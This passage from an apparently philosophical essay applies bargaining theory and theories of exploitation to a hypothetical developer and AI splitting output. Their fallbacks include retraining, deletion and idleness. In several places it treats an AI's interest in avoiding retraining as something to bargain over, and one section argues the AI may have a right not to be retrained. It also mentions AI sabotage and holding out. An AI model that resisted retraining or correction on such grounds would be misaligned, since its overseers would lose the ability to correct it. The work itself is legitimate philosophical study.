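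How much weight this deserves depends on whether the floor at zero is real. A deal might include something else the AI would dislike, such as letting the developer alter some of its goals. If the developer valued that, its claim would rise above 100 and the two solutions would move closer together. Using the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution therefore requires knowing the best deal each side could get, even though neither expects to get it. Nash's solution requires knowing only the fallbacks and the deals near the one the parties will reach.

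### The starting point usually matters more

The choice of fallback generally matters more than the choice of formula. Going from the idle baseline to the threat of retraining raises the developer's share by 35 units under Nash's solution and by 22.8 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Changing the formula while keeping the same fallback changes the share by at most 17.1 units, and in two of the four rows it makes no difference. Two people who agree that bargaining should start from the idle baseline don't need to settle which of these solutions is right, as long as each side could in principle receive the whole 100 units.

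Deletion is an exception. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, the developer gains 10.4 units by threatening deletion instead of idleness, but it would gain 17.1 if the parties switched to Nash's formula. In general, the formula matters when one side's possible gain is much larger than the other's. This can happen when a severe threat is made against a party with nothing to give in return, when the law limits one side's share, or when the AI wants little.

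The philosopher John Rawls rejected bargaining solutions as a basis for justice in 1958, because "to each according to his threat advantage" did not seem to him a principle of fairness. Replacing Nash's formula with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not meet the objection that threats should not count at all, because the developer still gains from being able to retrain the AI.

### Is an equal fraction a fair division?

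A theorem in Rachmilevitch's *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (2011) gives an arbitrator one reason to use equal fractions. He starts with two ideas of fairness, that both sides should gain equally from the deal and that both should fall equally short of their claims. From the retraining threat point, equal gains lead to an 85/15 split, with each side 55 units better off than without a deal. Equal losses lead to 65/35, with each side 35 units short of its claim. The Kalai–Smorodinsky split of 72.8/27.2 lies between them.

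Rachmilevitch proved that, for two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only rule that always gives each party at least the smaller of the two amounts it would get under equal gains and equal losses, and that doesn't depend on the units used to measure utility. The result is most useful when the parties' utilities have no common unit. In the running example they have one, so an arbitrator could choose equal gains or equal losses directly. The theorem then shows that Kalai–Smorodinsky is a reasonable compromise between the two, but not why anyone should compromise.

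Equal fractions also give the same answer whether the parties measure gains over having no deal or sacrifices from an ideal, because keeping 61.1% of a possible gain is the same as giving up 38.9% of it. Nalebuff (2019), in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, points out that Nash's axioms lead to different results under the two descriptions. But the property doesn't single out equal fractions. Nalebuff concludes only that a solution with it must lie between equal relative gains and the largest total of relative gains. In the retraining case, that would allow the developer anything from 72.8 to 100 units, a range that includes Nash's 85.

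Binmore is suspicious of choosing two reference points, rescaling utilities to fit them, and then calling equal numbers fair. He shows that the same procedure can make Nash's solution look fair. If we set each party's utility at 0 without a deal and at 1 under Nash's solution, each gains exactly one unit from Nash's solution, but that gives little reason to choose it. Anyone defending equal relative concessions must therefore explain why the top of the scale should be each party's best conceivable deal. In common units the concessions are unequal, since the developer gives up 27.2 from its claim and the AI gives up 42.8.

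### Do claims have any force?

Gauthier thought that equally rational bargainers would arrive at equal relative concessions without an arbitrator, since nobody can expect another rational person to make a concession that he would refuse to make in the same position. Binmore accepts this for people in identical circumstances, but says that Gauthier extends it to people in different circumstances, treating their positions as equivalent whenever they face the same range of relative concessions. Binmore finds no defence of this step in the book. The developer could accept that it is no more rational than the AI and still deny that giving up 38.9% of a possible 70 is the same sort of act as giving up 38.9% of a possible 110.

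This is part of why Binmore calls Gauthier's principles "idiosyncratic". He thinks that no rule of rational bargaining holds regardless of context. One must first describe how the parties negotiate and then work out what self-interested players would do. He favours models with as few artificial rules as possible, such as alternating offers with very short delays, and these lead to Nash's solution. (If one side is more impatient, it gets less.)

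Some models do lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In one that the economist Hervé Moulin designed in 1984, the players bid probabilities for the right to propose terms, and a referee runs a lottery between a proposal and no deal. Binmore asks who organised such a game, where the referee came from and what makes the players obey. These are good questions if a developer and an AI bargain on their own, but a regulator that wanted equal relative concessions could answer them by writing the rules and providing the referee.

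Binmore also doubts that stating a claim accomplishes anything. In Gauthier's account, both sides already know the feasible set and the disagreement point, so each can work out the other's claim in advance. The AI therefore learns nothing when the developer announces that it could take all 100 units. That leaves only the stage at which the two sides make their demands, which Binmore sees as essentially the demand game that Nash had already solved. If he is right, the developer has no reason to accept 72.8 when it can expect 85.

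Gauthier did explain why a party might refuse terms that are better than nothing. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons, 1994) describes his explanation as a comparison of two dispositions. A broadly compliant party accepts any deal that is better than no deal, while a narrowly compliant one insists on at least a fair share. If everyone knew that an AI was broadly compliant, developers would have reason to demand almost everything from it. They would not have this reason if the AI was known to be narrowly compliant.

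Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a gap in this argument, which Koons explains with a series of games. One party that holds out for fair terms loses every deal with parties that insist on more, and has almost no effect on how many such parties there are. Parties that accept whatever they can get still benefit when others hold out, because holdouts discourage parties from insisting on more than fair terms. Each party therefore does better by leaving others to hold out. In the running example, an AI that refused anything under 27.2 would be retrained if its developer insisted on 85, and would end up with −40 instead of 15. Its firmness would help it only if the developer knew of it in advance and believed it.

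Koons proposes a repair in which fair-minded parties also refuse to deal with anyone who tolerates unfair terms. In his three-player game, this makes fair dealing by all three stable, meaning that none gains by changing course alone. But the game has three other stable outcomes, in each of which two players take most of the gains at the third's expense. The repair would also stabilise any other shared standard of fairness, so the choice of standard is largely a matter of coordination, and Koons expects precedent to influence it strongly. He does see one advantage in Gauthier's standard, which is that the party that benefits least is the most likely to leave, so a scheme that makes the smallest benefit as large as possible should lose fewer members.

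### More than two parties

Equalizing the parties' concessions and minimizing the largest concession give the same result for two parties but can give different results for three. Suppose that two AIs both want 100 units of computing time that only one of them can use, and that the developer gains 100 whichever one gets it. Without a deal, everyone gets nothing. Each party can claim 100. If the AIs toss a coin, each has an expected payoff of 50 and so concedes 50%. To make all three concessions equal, the developer would have to give up 50 of its 100, which would help neither AI. Gauthier's principle requires only that the largest concession be as small as possible, so the developer can keep its 100.

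Rachmilevitch's argument for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also fails with three or more parties. He proved that no rule for that many parties can both be independent of the units of utility and give every party at least the smaller of its equal-gain and equal-loss payoffs.

It is also less clear what each party may claim. If everyone could claim whatever would leave the others no worse off than with no cooperation at all, one member of a large group could claim nearly everything the rest produced. Gauthier said in 1986 that the others would exclude anyone who tried. Koons reports that Gauthier made this more precise in two replies to critics, where he required each party's claim to leave the others at least what they could get by cooperating without it. In large groups, this limit is much lower than the first. Koons argues that, as a group grows, each party's claim approaches what its participation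 adds, and the parties receive close to their full claims. Disputes about the formula, and even about the starting point, then matter less.

That limit takes other people's ability to cooperate into account, but it assumes that everyone bargains alone. Koons shows what can happen if some of them join forces first, using an example in which three people choose among schemes with these payoffs:

| Scheme | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
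|---|---|---|---|
| equal shares | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| favours the first two | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| excludes the third from any benefit | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| favours one person (three versions) | 4 or 1 | 4 or 1 | 4 or 1 |

Any two of the three parties can also get 1 each without the third. If each party bargains individually, it starts from 0 and can claim 4, since the other two must get at least 1 each. Equal shares then require each party to give up half of its possible gain, and no other division has a smaller maximum relative concession.

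Now suppose the first two commit to bargaining as a bloc. They have 1 each without the third person, and they can claim 5 each because the third has nothing to fall back on. Equal shares would now require each of them to concede 75% of their possible gain. The scheme that favours them requires them to concede 50% each and the third person 62.5%. Its largest concession is smaller, so Gauthier's principle selects it. Forming a bloc raises the first two's payoffs from 2 to 3 each and lowers the third person's from 2 to 1.5.

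Koons calls this a model for the tyranny of the majority. It is a serious problem for Gauthier because both outcomes satisfy the same principle, and which one results depends on who teamed up beforehand. To get an impartial result, he would have to require people to bargain as individuals, but self-interested people would have no reason to comply. Developers could gain by bargaining together against an AI, and so could several AIs against a developer.

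### What Gauthier changed

Gauthier defended the details of *Morals by Agreement* for several years and then gave many of them up. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006) dates the change to 1993 and describes his move from parties who bargain to parties who deliberate about how to live together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also switched that year from minimax relative concession to Nash's solution. In the running example, this switch would have changed his split from 72.8/27.2 to 85/15 if he had been willing to start from the retraining threat.

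Gauthier later returned to a view close to his original one in "Twenty-Five On" (*Ethics*, 2013). Neill (2017), in *The Gauthier Contract*, describes the restated principle, maximin proportionate gain, which requires the smallest fraction of potential gain that any party receives to be as large as possible. A party's fraction gained is 1 minus its relative concession, so the restated principle picks the same division as the original when the claims and starting point are the same.

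Gauthier did change his justification for this division. In 1986, he had argued that people trying to get as much as possible for themselves would arrive at it. In 2013, he asked what terms people would accept if they could choose together how to deal with one another. He now thought it irrational for the members of a group to each settle for less when they could all get more by acting together, and he didn't want their shares to depend on their ability to make threats.

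Binmore's objections are weaker against this version, because it no longer predicts the result of haggling between self-interested parties. But a developer that could get 85 units by haggling now needs some other reason to accept 72.8. Uzan-Milofsky had already objected that Gauthier's earlier work, by assuming everyone seeks mutual advantage, in effect gives them equal bargaining power and so assumes the morality it is meant to derive. The same objection applies to the 2013 version. This objection undermines Gauthier's attempt to derive morality from rational choice, but it would not matter to a regulator that already wanted to treat the two sides as equals and needed a rule for doing so.

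## Shares measured from an uncoerced starting point: Gauthier's proviso and its alternatives

Gauthier applied minimax relative concession only from an uncoerced disagreement point. He wanted terms that the parties would have reason to keep, and he thought that nobody has reason to keep terms extracted by force. In the running example, this requirement excludes the threats of deletion and retraining before anyone calculates a share.

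### The masters and the slaves

*Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights* (Saar, 2021) retells the story Gauthier used to make this case. In a society of masters and slaves, the masters spend heavily to keep the slaves obedient, and the slaves suffer greatly. The masters realise that both groups would be better off if the slaves served willingly, because some of the money spent on force could pay for better conditions. They free the slaves in return for a promise of voluntary service. Both sides gain relative to slavery, and any of the bargaining solutions could divide the gain.

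Gauthier thought the freed slaves would not keep their promise. The bargain looked acceptable only because of the coercion, and once the coercion stopped, they would have no reason to go on serving. He added that it would be irrational to become the kind of person who keeps such bargains, since this would encourage others to use force first and bargain afterwards.

The economist James Buchanan replied that the masters could always bring slavery back, which gives the former slaves a reason to serve. His reply works only if the masters keep the power to coerce after the deal. An AI that works for 15 units under the threat of retraining has reason to continue for as long as the developer could still retrain it. If a court took that power away, the AI could stop and demand at least 35. Since developers normally keep full control of their systems, Buchanan's reply is stronger for an AI than for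 freed slaves, who may be able to leave or fight back. But it doesn't answer Gauthier's point about incentives. If an AI will honour any deal better than what the developer threatens, the developer has a reason to find a worse threat.

### What the proviso forbids

John Locke held that people could make unowned things their property if they left "enough and as good" for others. Robert Nozick interpreted this proviso as a ban on making anyone worse off by acquiring property. Gauthier extended the ban to interaction in general and added an exception. Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?* that Gauthier's version forbids worsening others' situation unless this is necessary to avoid worsening one's own. Failing to improve someone's situation does not count as worsening it.

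Gauthier decides whether one party has made another worse off by comparing the second party's situation with what it would have been without the first. This comparison is unclear for an AI, which would not exist without its developer, so the running example uses the idle baseline instead.

The developer's refusal to deal passes the test because it leaves the AI idle at 0, which fails to better the AI's situation but does not worsen it. The AI may likewise refuse to work. The developer's use of another system also passes, because it gives the developer 30 units and leaves this AI at 0.

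Retraining fails the proviso because the developer gains 30 units by making the AI 40 units worse off. Deletion also fails, because it makes the AI 60 units worse off without saving the developer from any loss. The developer would not gain from deleting the AI, but it improves its position by threatening to.

The exception matters for the dangerous AIs that safety researchers worry about. If the developer would lose 30 units to sabotage by an AI left intact, and only deletion could prevent this, the proviso would permit deletion because it would reduce the developer's loss to 5. But the proviso applies to both sides, so an AI that followed it would not commit the sabotage. The exception is therefore needed only when the developer can't rely on the AI to comply.

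If deletion and retraining are excluded, the developer's best remaining fallback is to use another system. With that fallback as the disagreement point, (30, 0), the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give 65 to the developer and 35 to the AI. The AI's share is 20 units larger than under the threat of retraining in Nash's solution, and 7.8 units larger in Kalai–Smorodinsky's.

Gauthier also used the proviso to derive rights. Saar describes a two-step test in which one checks whether an action violates the proviso, and then whether interfering with the action would. If only the interference would, the person has a right to act. An AI that only kept its present goals would therefore have a right not to be retrained, at least under the idle baseline. On Saar's reading, people have these rights only as potential cooperators, not because of any inherent feature such as being human. An AI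 could therefore have them without being conscious, but it would lose them if it had nothing to offer.

### Threats and offers

A threat is a proposal to leave someone below a baseline if they refuse, and an offer is a proposal to raise them above it if they accept. Suppose the developer tells the AI to work for 15 units or be retrained. This is a threat if the baseline is idleness, because refusing would take the AI from 0 to −40. But if the developer was going to retrain the AI next week anyway, and the baseline is the expected course of events, it is an offer, because refusing would leave the AI at −40, where it was already heading, and accepting would raise it to 15. The masters' proposal is likewise an offer if the baseline is slavery and a threat if the baseline is freedom.

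We therefore have to choose a baseline before we can judge whether a deal was voluntary. Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, finds a similar gap in the principle of free contract, under which governments should not stop a deal that adults make voluntarily and that harms nobody else. Applying the principle requires an account of what "voluntary" means. A developer can't show that the AI accepted 15 units voluntarily just by pointing out that it agreed.

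Using the expected course of events as the baseline would favour developers that retrain their systems routinely, since they could offer to cancel each planned retraining in exchange for concessions. The idle baseline avoids this but may permit too much. Suppose a developer has given an AI 20 units a month for years and says it will stop unless the AI accepts worse terms. This is a threat compared with how the developer has treated the AI so far, but compared with idleness the developer is only withholding a benefit, which the proviso allows. Saar mentions the political theorist James Fishkin's objection that the proviso misses some blatant examples of coercion. Whether this is one of them depends on whether the AI was entitled to keep receiving the 20 units, which the proviso does not settle.

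### Why would the stronger side accept the proviso?

A developer that can get 85 units by threatening to retrain the AI needs a reason to accept 65. Gauthier's answer is that among equally rational parties, a disposition is rational for one only if it is rational for all. Broad compliance, or accepting anything better than no deal, fails this test because it rewards others for demanding more. Insisting on more than fair terms also fails, because it succeeds only against those who accept less. That leaves narrow compliance, which everyone could adopt. But equally rational parties can differ in power, and the developer may ask why it should have the same disposition as an AI in a much weaker position.

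Koons considers the more practical reason that preying on others is wasteful. In his example, two people can bargain from a starting point that either reflects or ignores what they could gain by predation. If it ignores those gains, they each get 3 when neither preys on the other and 2 when either does. If it reflects them, a lone predator gets 4 and the victim 1, so both become predators and get 2 each. Both would therefore prefer the starting point that ignores predation.

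Koons finds a flaw in this argument. The parties could bargain from a hypothetical conflict, based on their natural strengths and weaknesses, and disregard anything they had spent on attack or defence. Neither would then gain by spending more, but the stronger party would keep its advantage. Similarly, the developer and the AI could agree to count the developer's present ability to retrain and disregard any threats that either side developed later. This would prevent an arms race, but under Nash's solution the split would still be 85/15.

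The weak can sometimes force the strong to accept the proviso. Koons imagines one strong but unproductive person facing two weak but productive people who bargain together. The two get 3 each from a deal whose starting point excludes predation, 1 each from a deal whose starting point includes it, and 2 each if they do without the strong person. They can therefore refuse the deal that starts from predation, and the strong person has to accept the proviso because she gets nothing without a deal. A single AI facing its developer cannot do this, since it gets 0 at best without a deal.

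Gauthier also argued that threats are idle if rational people would not choose to carry them out. Binmore replies that rational bargainers never carry out their threats because they always reach agreement, but that the terms they agree on depend on what would happen if they did not. His reply applies to the threat of retraining, which the developer would willingly carry out, but not to the threat of deletion, which still needs something to enforce it.

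Binmore finds Gauthier's criteria for the starting point ad hoc. He thinks the circumstances of the bargain should leave only one possible starting point. Two other proposals come closer to this because they exclude some threats based on what the parties would actually do, without assuming anything about how they ought to treat each other.

### Fallbacks that each side would choose for its own sake

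Diffractor made one of these proposals in a post on the forum LessWrong, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. The post begins with the fact that the CoCo value, like Nash's solution, rewards players for finding new ways to hurt each other.

Diffractor traces the problem to Kalai and Kalai's axiom that an extra option never leaves a player with less, and uses the game of chicken to argue against it. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent will swerve. If its driver can steer, the opponent can demand that he swerve some of the time, so being able to steer leaves that driver worse off. People may be willing to pay someone who cannot avoid harming them, but that doesn't mean they should pay someone who could easily do something else.

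Diffractor therefore requires the fallbacks to form an equilibrium, meaning that each side's action is its best response to the other's if talks fail. The parties then split the surplus equally from that point. This rules out deletion as a fallback, because the developer would not choose it once talks had failed.

The developer can still use retraining, which is worth as much to it as using another system. Both are best responses to the AI's refusal, and so is any lottery between them. If the developer would retrain with probability *p*, and otherwise use another system, the disagreement point is (30, −40*p*) and the shares are

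developer: 65 + 20*p*  AI: 35 − 20*p*

The developer could therefore get anything from 65 to 85 units, depending on what it would do when it is indifferent between retraining and using another system. One could narrow this range by discarding any equilibrium that is worse for one side and no better for the other, which rules out any chance of retraining and leaves a 65/35 split. But if retraining were even slightly more profitable than using another system, it would be the developer's only best response, and the split would be 85/15 again. Using an equilibrium as the fallback therefore excludes harm that the developer would inflict only for leverage, but not harm that it would inflict for profit.

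Discarding the inferior equilibria doesn't settle the starting point when the two sides prefer different equilibria. Suppose the AI can run jobs of its own, and that if talks fail, both sides will want the same spare computing cluster. Using it alone is worth 20 units, staying off it is worth 0, and if both use it, their jobs crash and each loses 10. In one equilibrium the developer uses the cluster and the AI stays off, and in another they change places. If agreeing still produces at most 100 units, the developer and the AI split them 60/40 starting from the first equilibrium and 40/60 starting from the second. Each side wants to start from the equilibrium that favours it, so they would have to bargain over where to start.

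Diffractor prefers a correlated equilibrium, in which both sides base their actions on a shared random signal such as a coin toss. A fair coin would give each side 10 units on average and lead to an even split. But a coin that gave the developer the cluster 90% of the time would also be an equilibrium, and would give the developer 58 units. Diffractor acknowledges that the proposal leaves this choice open. A reader suggests that the parties could also bargain over the fallback, and repeat this until the remaining difference was too small to argue about, though nothing guarantees that it would shrink.

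Another reader points out that equilibrium fallbacks give the parties an extra reason to change their preferences before they bargain. A developer could, for instance, leave the decision to a department whose budget grows each time it deletes an uncooperative AI. Deletion would then be in the department's own interest, so the threat would count again.

### Alternatives that matter only if someone would take them

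The other proposal comes from models in which the parties take turns making offers. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two such models in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. In one, the parties face a risk of breakdown, as in the model van Damme described, and in the other they are impatient to settle. The outcomes of both models approach Nash's solution as the risk or impatience shrinks, so modellers can also use them to choose the disagreement point.

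Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, distinguish three ways in which parties can fail to agree. One party may leave to take an outside option, an outside event may end the talks, or the talks may drag on. If delay is the main pressure to agree, the disagreement point is what each side gets while the talks continue. If the main pressure is the risk of a breakdown, the disagreement point is what each side would get after a breakdown. In both cases, an outside option does not set the disagreement point, and it affects the terms only if it is worth more to a party than the share that party would otherwise get.

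Suppose that the developer and the AI are equally patient, that the AI stays idle while they talk, and that each round of delay makes an agreement worth 1% less. Without outside options, the side that makes the first offer gets 50.25 units and the other gets 49.75. If the developer could leave for another system worth 30 units, this split wouldn't change, because the developer can get about 50 by making a counter-offer. As the rounds get shorter, the split approaches 50/50.

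If the other system were worth 60, the developer would leave rather than accept 50. The AI would then have to offer 60 but no more, because the developer has no better alternative. The table shows how much the shares depend on whether the value of another system is the disagreement payoff or an outside option.

| Value of another system to the developer | Developer's share if this is the disagreement payoff | Developer's share if this is an outside option |
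|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 90 | 95 | 90 |

The split is even only if the developer can't use the other system until it has given up on this AI. In Binmore's example of wage negotiations, the disagreement point is what the workers and the firm receive during a strike. A software company can often run a substitute while it negotiates. The 30 units are then likewise what it receives before an agreement is reached, so they belong in the disagreement point, and the split is 65/35. The developer couldn't use retraining this way, because retraining would change the party it was negotiating with.

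Intermediate cases are possible too. Let λ be the rate at which outside events end such talks, and ρ the rate at which both sides discount later payoffs. If each side gets nothing while talks drag on, the survey's formula for its disagreement payoff is

λ / (λ + ρ) × its payoff after a breakdown

Suppose the two rates are equal and the developer would use another system after a breakdown. Its disagreement payoff is 15, and it gets 57.5 units. If it would retrain the AI instead, the disagreement point is (15, −20) and the developer gets 67.5 units. The risk of an interruption therefore restores part of the advantage of being able to retrain, even when the developer would never walk out to do so.

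The result also depends on when a party can leave. In the standard model, it can leave only after rejecting an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to improve its terms. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a party can leave as soon as the other side rejects its offer, like a caller who makes a final offer and hangs up. The threat to leave is credible in only some equilibria of that game. A developer that could start retraining as soon as the AI rejected its offer would be in a similar position, and the model would no longer guarantee an even split.

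When the principle does apply, the size of the AI's loss does not affect the split. Suppose retraining were worth 60 to the developer and still made the AI 40 worse off. If retraining were the disagreement point, Nash's solution would give the developer all 100 units. If it were an outside option, the developer would get 60.

The outside-option principle still lets the developer gain from a harmful alternative if it is profitable enough. If retraining were worth 80 to the developer and another system were still worth 30, the developer would get 80. Gauthier's proviso would exclude retraining however much it was worth, and starting from the other system would give the developer 65. The proviso is therefore worse for the AI than the outside-option principle when the developer would gain little from retraining, and better when the developer would gain a lot. The two can also be combined, using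 the proviso to determine which alternatives the developer may use and the outside-option principle to determine when those alternatives affect the split. The split would then stay at 50/50 however profitable retraining became, as long as the other system was worth less than 50 and the developer couldn't use it during the talks.

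## Unfair terms that leave both sides better off: Wertheimer on exploitation

If the developer threatens to retrain the AI, Nash's solution gives the developer 85 units and the AI 15. Gauthier objected to such threats. But the developer could reply that the AI has no grievance, because it is 55 units better off than it would be after retraining and 15 better off than if it had stayed idle. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer addressed replies like this in *Exploitation* (1996). He held that exploiting people means taking unfair advantage of them, which is possible even in a deal that benefits both sides.

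### A loss measured against fair terms

Wertheimer summarised his account in 2001 in the first version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation*. He distinguishes harmful exploitation, such as slavery, which leaves the victim worse off than no deal, from mutually advantageous exploitation, which leaves both sides better off. His main example of the mutually advantageous kind is a hardware shop that raises the price of a snow shovel from $15 to $30 after a sudden blizzard. A customer who would pay more than $30 gains by buying it. If the shop exploits her, it does so by charging too much, and she is worse off only compared with buying at a fair price.

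The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that such a customer could have no grievance. He called the wrong a "free-floating evil", one that is bad for nobody. Wertheimer replies with a case in which nobody would have a grievance. Two patients need blood, but the only blood available is compatible with just one of them. Giving it to her takes nothing from the other patient, who could not have used it. The customer is different, because the shop could have sold her the same shovel for $15. The developer could also have agreed to other terms, so whether the AI gained or lost depends on what we compare its 15 units with.

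| Alternative | AI's payoff there | Difference the 85/15 split makes to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| retraining | −40 | +55 |
| idleness | 0 | +15 |
| Nash's split without the threat of retraining | 35 | −20 |
| an even split of the output | 50 | −35 |

The two are dividing a fixed output, so the developer's gain comes partly at the AI's expense, even though both are better off. But this alone doesn't give the AI a valid complaint, because the developer could equally say that it would have done better with 95 units. Wertheimer therefore needs a standard of fair terms to judge whether such a complaint is valid.

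One party's desperation does not by itself make a deal exploitative. A surgeon who charges a dying patient a reasonable fee does not exploit her, even though she cannot refuse. Likewise, an AI is not exploited merely because it has nowhere else to go.

Wertheimer also distinguishes consensual exploitation from nonconsensual exploitation, which involves coercion or fraud. He defines coercion as threatening to leave someone below a baseline. If the baseline is idleness, a deal that the AI accepts to avoid retraining is both good for it and nonconsensual. Coercion is relatively easy to condemn, but it is harder to judge a developer that threatens nothing worse than leaving the AI idle and still gets 85 units, perhaps because the AI is much more impatient to settle.

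### Why equal gains cannot be the test

An obvious standard for fair terms is that both sides should gain equally. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* gives an example in which this seems right. An employee's work is worth $10 an hour to her employer, who pays her $3, just above the $2 she needs to survive. Of the $8 surplus, the employer takes $7 and the employee gets $1. The uneven division plausibly explains what is wrong with the wage.

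Suppose a thirsty hiker, lost in the desert, pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She would die without it and values her life at $1 million. The water is worth almost nothing to the seller, so he gains about $1,000 while she gains $999,000, or 99.9% of the surplus. The view that exploitation means taking most of the surplus can't explain this case, because it implies that the hiker is exploiting the seller. To equalize their gains, she would have to pay about $500,000.

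Wertheimer points out that exploiters are often in the seller's position. The seller can demand a high price because he would lose little if there were no deal, while the hiker would lose everything. The side with more power may therefore gain less from the deal.

The AI's position resembles the hiker's. The developer and the AI each gain 55 units relative to the retraining threat point, so the 85/15 split passes the test of equal gains. But 40 of the AI's 55 units come from avoiding a harm that the developer itself threatened. If retraining would harm the AI by 70 units, even a deal in which it worked for nothing would pass the test. If the developer's fallback is instead to use another system and leave the AI idle, the gains are 55 and 15, and the 85/15 split fails. The test is therefore useless until we have chosen a starting point, and that choice is most of what the developer and the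 AI disagree about.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects Nash's solution as a general test of fairness for a similar reason. A traveller whose hotel room was burgled needs money quickly and has only her phone to sell. She would accept $100 and the only buyer would pay $200, so Nash's solution sets the price at $150, although with more time she could have sold the phone for $1,000. The calculation takes her desperation as given and leaves out the burglary that caused it. Terms can also be fair without matching Nash's solution. If two people could have 50 units each but foolishly waste 10 apiece, the result is inefficient but not unfair to either.

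### The competitive price

Wertheimer's own candidate for the fair price is the competitive price, which would arise among many informed buyers and sellers, none under special pressure. In *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, Richard explains the idea with Wertheimer's case of a motorist stranded in a snowstorm. The motorist would pay up to 100 for a tow, and a rescuer would do it for as little as 50. If she is the only rescuer, she can charge 100. If a second rescuer arrives with the same costs, competition brings the price down to 50. The motorist still has to pay one of them, but neither can take unfair advantage of him. Wertheimer concludes that 50 is also the fair price when only one rescuer turns up.

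In the running example, suppose a second developer could use the AI equally well. Like the first, it could get 30 units from another system instead, so neither developer would give the AI more than 70. If they competed for its work, its share would rise to about 70, and even an equal split of the output would give it too little. But if many AIs could do the job and would accept anything better than idleness, competition between them would push the share towards zero. Because AIs are easy to copy, it is hard to say how many sellers we should imagine. The standard is clearer about the threat of retraining, which puts special pressure on one seller and so should not affect the AI's share.

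How to treat pressure that affects everyone is less clear. John Locke, who held a similar view of fair prices, thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. But he allowed a merchant to charge more for corn in a town near famine than in a well-supplied one, because the higher price was the general rate there. If all developers retrained AIs that refused to work, low pay could become the general rate too. Wertheimer accepted that a competitive price "may or may not be a 'just price'", and claimed only that it might well be non-exploitative.

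Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, gives a counterexample to Wertheimer's standard. He imagines a society with many women and few men, where the women work long hours raising babies for pay, while the men work little and earn high salaries. Nothing restricts competition, so the prices seem fair by Wertheimer's standard, yet the men seem to exploit the women. Vrousalis also doubts that a very poor person exploits a very rich one by overcharging. Wertheimer disagrees, because he thinks exploitation depends on the transaction, not on how well off each side is overall. On his view, a developer could not excuse an unfair split by pointing out that the AI had plenty of other resources.

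The ban on special pressure also needs refining. Someone who forgot her lunch will pay more for a sandwich, but that isn't unfair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the higher price looks more unfair if somebody stole her lunch. Perhaps we can't judge the terms without knowing how the weaker side became weak.

### Other grounds for calling the terms unfair

The philosopher Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. One side exploits the other if the injustice causes it to gain more from their deal and the other to gain less. Suppose that justice gives the AI a right not to be retrained, but the law doesn't protect that right. If it did, Nash's solution would give the AI 35 units instead of 15, so the deal that gives it 15 would be exploitative. But if AIs have no such right and nobody has wronged this one in any other way, the deal would not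 be exploitative on Steiner's account, even if the AI received only one unit.

The economist John Roemer asks what would happen if a group left society with a specified share of society's assets. The group is exploited if leaving would make it better off and the rest worse off, and if the rest dominate it. The answer depends on what the group may take with it. An AI that could take only what it legally owns would leave with nothing and be worse off than with 15 units. If it could take half the developer's hardware and produce 40 units alone, it would be better off leaving, which meets the first of Roemer's three conditions. So to apply his test, we first have to decide whether an AI is entitled to an equal share of anything.

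Critics doubt that exploitation requires an earlier injustice. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski imagines someone who gets lost in the desert through her own poor planning and meets a rescuer who demands everything she owns. The demand is exploitative even though nobody had wronged her before. Profiting from an injustice is also not enough to make a deal exploitative. If an arsonist burns down a house and a builder charges the normal price to replace it, the builder profits from the crime without exploiting the owner.

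Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder think it is wrong to profit from others' unmet basic needs without ensuring that those needs are met. If the AI needed 20 units to keep its own projects running, 15 would be too little. The developer could give it 20 and still have 80, well above the 30 it could get without the AI. But some AIs may have no basic needs, and others may have only those their developers gave them. Sample and Snyder also base the duty to meet these needs on the inherent value of human beings, so they would need a further argument to include AIs.

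Meeting basic needs doesn't guarantee fair terms. One rich person can buy another's yacht for far too little, and two very poor people can trade fairly without meeting each other's needs. If the AI could manage on 10 units, giving it 15 would be fair on the basic-needs account, even if the developer could easily have given more.

Vrousalis thinks domination is what makes exploitation wrong. In his central example, someone finds a person trapped in a pit and could easily help her out, but will do so only if she signs a sweatshop contract. For Vrousalis, this is wrong because the rescuer makes her serve him and uses his power over her to enrich himself, regardless of whether bad luck or her own laziness put her there. An AI that works because its developer could otherwise retrain it is in much the same position, and a larger share would not change that. On this view, even a 50/50 split would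 be exploitative if the AI accepted it because of the developer's power, while an 85/15 split would not be if the developer had no such power over the AI.

The domination account considers power, which the shares alone leave out, but it doesn't determine which share is fair. It may also count too many transactions as exploitation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a sandwich seller has some power over a hungry customer and profits from it, but it is hard to see anything wrong with the sale unless the price is unfair. Vrousalis could reply that buying lunch does not make the customer the seller's servant. A developer would find it harder to give that reply about its AI if the developer controls whether the AI runs and what goals the AI has.

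The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson adds the condition that exploiters believe, or ought to believe, that their unfair gain wrongs the other side. He argues that slightly unfair deals are everywhere and that usually neither side knows which of them got too much, so it would be odd to blame either. On his account, a developer convinced that nobody can wrong an AI would not be exploiting its AI, however little it paid, unless the conviction was negligent. Some slaveholders may have sincerely believed in a natural hierarchy of races, but the belief was negligent because they had plenty of evidence against it. A developer that avoided finding out whether its AI had interests could be negligent in the same way.

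### Can an unfair deal be worse than no deal?

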